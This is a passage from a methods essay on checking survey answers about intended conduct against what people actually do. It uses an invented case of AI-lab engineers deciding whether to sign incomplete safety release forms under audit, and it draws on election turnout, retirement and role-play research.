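The survey may also change what the 60 staff do. In *To Stop or Not to Stop* (2026), a study of smartphone habits, several participants said questions about their intentions had made them reflect on their phone use, and this reflection may have changed how they used their phones. The researchers could check for this effect among the staff by observing some they never surveyed.

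### Whether the rates carry over

The estimate of 40 percent assumes that people in the new survey will act like those of the 60 who gave the same answer. The margin of error doesn't account for the possibility that this assumption is wrong.

Elections are a good place to test self-predictions, because public records show who voted. Rogers and Aida (2013), in *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased*, compared these records with interviews conducted before three American elections. The last column below applies each election's rates to an imaginary survey in which 70 percent say they will vote and 30 percent say they won't.

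| Election | Voted, among those who said they would | Voted, among those who said they would not | Corrected turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential, 2008 | 87% | 55% | 77% |
| New Jersey, 2009 | 46% | 29% | 41% |
| Wisconsin recall, 2011 | 83% | 40% | 70% |

Two of the surveys also allowed answers such as "probably", which the table leaves out. Applying the 2008 rates to New Jersey would have overestimated turnout by 36 points. Both the elections and the people surveyed were different. The New Jersey survey covered black and Hispanic voters who had turned out in 2008 but not in 2006, while most of the 2008 interviews came from samples of registered voters across the country. Rates from a routine update signed by experienced staff could be just as misleading if applied to a major launch signed by newcomers.

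In all three elections, past voting predicted turnout better than stated intention did. Among New Jersey residents who said they would vote, 80 percent of those who had voted in both of the previous two general elections did so, compared with 40 percent of those who had voted in neither. A researcher could therefore ask engineers whether they have ever signed an incomplete form, and calculate separate rates for those who have and those who haven't. This requires observing more people, but it makes the rates more likely to apply to a new group.

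It is safest to observe staff chosen at random from those who answer the survey. According to *Regression calibration for time-to-event outcomes*, a paper on errors in medical data, carrying over a correction is a larger concern when the correction comes from a separate set of patients.

Researchers can also correct a survey in the opposite direction, by assuming that people who act alike give similar answers. Of the 26 staff who refused, 24 had said they would (92 percent, the *sensitivity*). Of the 34 who signed, only 10 had said they would (29 percent, the *specificity*). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which is about correcting the grades that AI models give to other models' work, uses a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

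P(act) = (s + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula gives 43 percent for the original 60 staff, as it should, but −3 percent for the new survey, which is impossible. The denominator is only 0.22, so the formula multiplies any error in s almost fivefold, and the margin of error is about 78 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability and recommends publishing the denominator with the result.

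The two formulas disagree because they hold different things constant. If an auditor makes more people refuse but doesn't change how candid they are, sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but the 50 and 17 percent change. *Mind your prevalence!* describes the same problem in medicine, where the share of positive predictions that are correct can change with how common a disease is, even if the test is just as good. The first formula is the better choice for more staff from the same company under the same oversight, but under new oversight neither formula is safe to use without new observations.

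### A correct level with the wrong effect

Suppose the researchers now observe another 60 staff, who expect an outside auditor to compare every form with the test logs (these numbers are also invented):

| | Nobody checks | An auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Say they would refuse | 48 of 60 (80%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |
| Refuse, among those who say they would | 24 of 48 (50%) | 45 of 54 (83%) |
| Refuse, among those who say they would sign | 2 of 12 (17%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
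| Actual refusal | 43% | 80% |
| Estimate using the rates from the unchecked group | 43% | 47% |

The estimate for the unchecked group is exactly right. But if the researchers use the same rates for both groups, the auditor appears to raise refusal by 3 points, when the real increase is 37 points. Most staff in both groups said they would refuse, and the auditor mainly changed how many of them actually refused.

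When both groups share the same rates, the corrected effect always equals (a − b) times the difference in what people say, so here it is one third of 10 points. A shared correction can shrink the stated effect, but it can't reveal an effect that is missing from the answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* therefore recommends that researchers justify any shared correction, and adds that when two results are close, a small remaining bias can reverse their order. Separate rates for each oversight condition avoid the problem, but precise estimates then require many staff. With 60 in each group, the margin of error on the 37-point effect is about 16 points.

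*Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) shows the opposite error in a study of retirement. It used an American survey that asked workers aged 50 to 65 how likely they were to have a paid job in two years, depending on their health.

| | Stated chance of being out of work | Actually out of work |
|---|---|---|
| In good health | 14.3% | 15.2% |
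| In poor health | 38.5% | 31.0% |
| Effect of poor health | 24.2 points | 15.8 points |

The survey answers were within a point of the actual figure for good health but overstated the effect of poor health by about half. Anyone who checked only the good-health figure would have trusted the survey too much. The benchmark is imperfect because health is not randomly assigned, but when Méango and colleagues adjusted for differences between people who fell ill and those who didn't, their estimate of the actual effect was slightly smaller still.

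A common rule of thumb is that conduct changes about half as much as intentions do. Webb and Sheeran (2006) give it some support in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, which combined 47 experiments that had successfully changed people's intentions. On average, intentions moved by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. But those experiments were designed to change behaviour by changing intentions. An auditor can also deter people who never intended to sign but would otherwise have given in on the day, so halving the stated effect could be a mistake. In *Causal Inference from Hypothetical Evaluations*, Bernheim, Björkegren and colleagues (2021) developed a more flexible method that lets the bias differ between conditions. According to Méango and colleagues, it still assumes that a change in the situation affects conduct only through what people say they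 would do, an assumption that fails in the invented example.

### Stronger tests

When a decision depends on the answer, the researcher can replace some of the imagined responses with observed conduct. The options, from least to most realistic, are a role-play exercise, a work task, a planted-fault test and a study of records. The more realistic options mostly cost more and carry a greater ethical burden.

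In a role-play, the engineer faces someone playing the manager, who argues back, and this interaction seems to matter. *Role thinking* describes students who tried to forecast decisions in nine conflicts by imagining themselves in each party's position. Naval postgraduates were right 31 percent of the time and organisational behaviour students 33 percent, compared with 28 percent for guessing. When groups acted out the roles, 60 percent of the forecasts were right. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) reports a similar gap, with 62 percent accuracy for role-plays and 31 percent for experts in game theory.

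These disputes involved parties who had to respond to each other, so role-play may help less when an engineer signs a form alone. The players also weren't at risk of losing a real job. Still, a role-play takes an afternoon and does little harm if people can stop at any time. It is worth running when the outcome probably depends on what the manager says next, and it can reveal arguments that the written scenario should include.

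In a *work task*, people's conduct is real, though the job is temporary. The researcher could hire developers for half a day, give them ten tests and enough time for eight, and pay a bonus for a form stating that all ten are complete. The researcher would use a computer to assign who expects an audit. Telling 50 from 35 percent requires 334 people, which would cost about $100,000 at an invented $300 each. Because the researcher would be tempting people to lie and hiding the purpose, participants should know beforehand that they are in a study, learn its purpose afterwards and be able to withdraw their data. Everyone should get the bonus. The expense is reasonable when a company or regulator needs to know roughly how much an audit deters false statements and has no access to real forms.

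Planted-fault tests take place in people's normal jobs. With *prior general consent*, staff agree that they may face a test sometime in the next year, without learning when or what kind. For the engineer, the fault might be a log that lists a test as finished although it stopped halfway. The tester must ensure that a missed fault can't do harm and that planted alarms don't distract anyone from real ones.

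Fair consent is harder to get from employees than from volunteers, because refusing may look suspicious. An outside team should therefore keep the list of who agreed, and the company should promise in writing not to use individual results in appraisals or discipline. People who have agreed may be more alert all year, so comparing two randomly chosen groups under different oversight is safer than relying on the catch rate itself. This test is worth the burden when overlooking a danger could seriously hurt people. A work task does less damage to trust when the aim is to find out whether engineers will knowingly sign a false form.

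Records show what people did before any researcher was involved. Comparing a year of release forms with the test logs may take little work if the company keeps both, but few companies will want an outsider to do it. The staff never agreed to take part, and the comparison could end someone's career. A separate team should match the forms with the logs and remove the names before the researchers see anything. Everyone should also agree beforehand on what happens if the team discovers that a dangerous model is in use.

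Records are most informative when the company randomly chooses which releases an auditor will check and tells the staff involved in advance. This is close to what List calls a natural field experiment, in which people do their daily work without knowing they are being studied. Such an experiment is worth the effort before a regulator imposes a costly form of auditing on a whole industry.

If the company chose the releases for other reasons, survey answers may help. Méango and colleagues compared people in good and poor health who had given similar answers beforehand, and a researcher could do the same with audited and unaudited engineers. This works only if the answers capture whatever made the two groups different, and answers about an invented release would not reveal a tight deadline on a real one. A version of the method works with anonymous surveys but is less precise. In the retirement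 study, it could only place the effect of poor health between about 4 and 23 points.

### A checklist for judging a study

Someone who reads that "auditors would cut false sign-offs by 60 percent" should look for answers to these questions:

1. Who answered, what jobs do they hold, and how many people ignored the invitation?
2. Did the researchers publish the full text of every version?
3. Did the text specify who checks, how often, what they can detect and what happens next?
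4. Did the question ask what people would do, should do or have done?
5. Who could have connected an answer to the person who gave it?
6. Did a computer assign the versions at random, and how many people dropped out of each?
7. Did respondents notice the oversight and believe in it?
8. Is the claim about a level or an effect, is the effect in points or as a proportion, and what is the margin of error?
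9. Has anyone compared the answers with conduct under the same oversight?
10. If the researchers corrected the answers, whom did they observe, how many, and under which conditions?
11. Did the researchers choose their main analysis before they saw the results?

The full text matters most because readers need it to judge what the respondents were answering. A "no" to the ninth question is normal at present. A study with that answer can still have value, but the researchers should describe their result as what people say they would do.

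The next table gives wording that each design can support if the study was well run and found an effect. The numbers are invented.

| Design | Wording it supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario with stand-ins | "Panel members said they would be less likely to sign if an auditor checked." | "Engineers sign less when an auditor checks." |
| Scenario with safety staff | "Of the 102 staff who answered, 30 percent said they would sign." | "Thirty percent of safety staff sign false forms." |
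| Scenario corrected with observed conduct | "About 40 percent would refuse (28 to 52), if these staff act like the 60 we observed." | "The true figure is 40 percent." |
| Work task | "Developers hired for half a day signed fewer false forms when they expected an audit." | "Audits will have the same effect at AI companies." |
| Planted-fault test | "Staff who had agreed to a test caught 30 percent of the planted faults." | "Staff catch 30 percent of real faults." |
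| Records without random audits | "Audited releases had fewer false forms, which may have other causes." | "The audits reduced false forms." |
| Records with random audits | "Announcing an audit reduced false forms at this company by 10 points." | "Audits reduce false forms by 10 points everywhere." |
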